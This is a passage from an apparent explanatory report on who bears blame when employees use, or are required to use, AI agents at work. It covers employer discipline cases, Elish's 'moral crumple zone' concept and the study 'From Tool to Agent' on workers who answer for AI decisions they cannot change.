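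The firm can usually discipline a worker who broke its rules, regardless of who compensates the customer. Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, employees must follow their employer's lawful instructions about their work, so a clerk who runs a forbidden agent and one who refuses to use a required agent can both be breaking the same duty. Most US employers can also dismiss staff without proving a good reason, while many other countries require a fair reason and procedure.

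Some employers have punished people for using AI. In July 2025 the US law firm Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner after a court filing cited a case that ChatGPT had invented. The partner had also broken the firm's ban on using AI. In a case reported in February 2026, KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in an internal course about AI.

Contractors can lose work in the same way. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelance writer had used AI to prepare it for King Features, which supplied it to newspapers. King Features said he had broken its policy on AI and stopped working with him. He accepted the blame, but editors had also let the list through without checking whether the books were real.

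Other employers have punished people for not using AI. Coinbase fired engineers who didn't start using its coding tools. Eric Vaughan, head of the software company IgniteTech, told *Fortune* in 2025 that it had replaced nearly 80% of its staff after many resisted his push to adopt AI. The company made many changes at once, so the figure doesn't show how many people lost their jobs for refusing to use a particular tool.

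It is harder to find public cases of employers disciplining staff for errors made by an agent that the employer required them to use. Such cases may be rare, or firms may settle them privately. The Horizon case shows that an organisation can punish people for errors made by a system they had to use. Amazon attributed its outage to "user error", which shows how a company can emphasise a worker's part in a failure without announcing any discipline. The HR tool whose users were told that "the risk is on you" suggests how an employer might prepare to hold workers responsible before an error occurs.

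A worker who wants to contest a punishment needs to know what evidence the employer has. The Economic Policy Institute and its partners want Congress to require human supervisors to follow a fair procedure when employers use AI to help decide on discipline or dismissal. Workers would get adequate warning before losing their jobs and a chance to correct faulty data. Walton also describes human review of major employment decisions as a way to create accountability and catch errors. Both proposals would matter if a firm used an agent's log to decide that a clerk had been careless, though neither is mainly about workers' own agents.

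### The moral crumple zone

Workers can be blamed for a machine's failures even if nobody sues or fires them. In a 2019 article, Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, calls these workers a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator for an accident likewise protects the reputation of the automated system and the organisations behind it.

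One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control room light went out when the system signaled the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The operators made a serious mistake, but the control room's instruments were misleading, and the plant's owners and designers had left them poorly prepared.

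The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then put the plane into a stall and didn't recover. Elish argues that accounts of pilot error gave too little weight to how automation had changed the pilots' skills and how suddenly it returned control to them. Bainbridge had warned of something similar decades earlier.

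The idea best fits a worker who has to approve the output of a required agent. Suppose the building-supplies firm gives a clerk two hours a day to approve 300 payments. That leaves 24 seconds for each, including opening the invoice. If a forged invoice gets through, the log will show that the clerk approved it, but not that the firm had made careful checking almost impossible.

Elish chose cases that illustrate the concept well, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame. The concept can also excuse operators too easily. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices, which fits Elish's argument, but they also found that the driver had been looking at her phone. She bore some responsibility, even if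 Uber deserved more blame than it received.

Experiments partly support the idea that blame falls on the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The participants were judging strangers in cars, and managers may judge differently when they know the worker.

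A clerk who secretly chose an agent, gave it access and ignored its work fits the concept poorly, because the clerk controlled most of what went wrong. But the firm could still use the clerk's rule-breaking to distract from its own failures, such as letting one account change a supplier's bank details without a second approval.

### Answering for decisions made by AI

Blame after an accident is an extreme form of a problem that some workers face every day, when they have to explain an AI system's decisions but cannot change them. *From Tool to Agent* examines this problem through interviews with 16 US workers: six in health care, five in finance and five in management or jobs that an AI system helped to organise. It calls this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker still answers for a result after some or all of the power to decide has moved to the AI.

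The systems in the study had three roles. As an assistant, the AI advised someone who made the decision. As an arbiter, it made a decision that a worker had to explain. As a manager, it directed people's work or made a recommendation that they were expected to follow.

| Role of the AI | Example | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags a possible problem on a medical scan | Ways to check the advice against their own judgement |
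| Arbiter | Approves or refuses a loan | Reasons they could give the customer, and a way to correct mistakes |
| Manager | Assigns shifts or ranks job candidates | Ways to question patterns in its decisions |

The problem was clearest in banks. One banker said of refused loans, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another had seen two customers in very similar situations get different answers and couldn't tell them why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought these circumstances should count, but they had little opportunity to add the information to the system or change the result.

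Workers could also have formal authority that was hard to use. A recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Following the recommendation needed no explanation, but if it turned out badly, the director might still have to answer for not having objected. A firm that lets clerks reject an agent's payments could create the same pressure by asking them to justify only the rejections.

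Each AI role in the study came mostly from one industry, so the differences could reflect banking, medicine or management rather than the role of the AI. The interviews didn't include the employers who had set up the systems or the customers affected by them. The systems included loan-approval and scheduling software, which don't necessarily use a language model or tools, so the study is only indirect evidence about the AI agents now used in offices.

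*From Tool to Agent* recommends that organisations decide before deployment where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output and what those people will need. At the building-supplies firm, this could mean giving the clerk the price list the pricing agent used, the power to withdraw a quote and enough time to read quotes before they go out. Otherwise the clerk would have to apologise to the builder for a price the clerk had never seen.

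The mismatch can be reversed when a clerk uses an agent without the firm's knowledge. The clerk decides what the agent may do, but the firm may have to pay for the result even though it had no chance to test or stop the agent, and disciplining the clerk afterwards doesn't change that.
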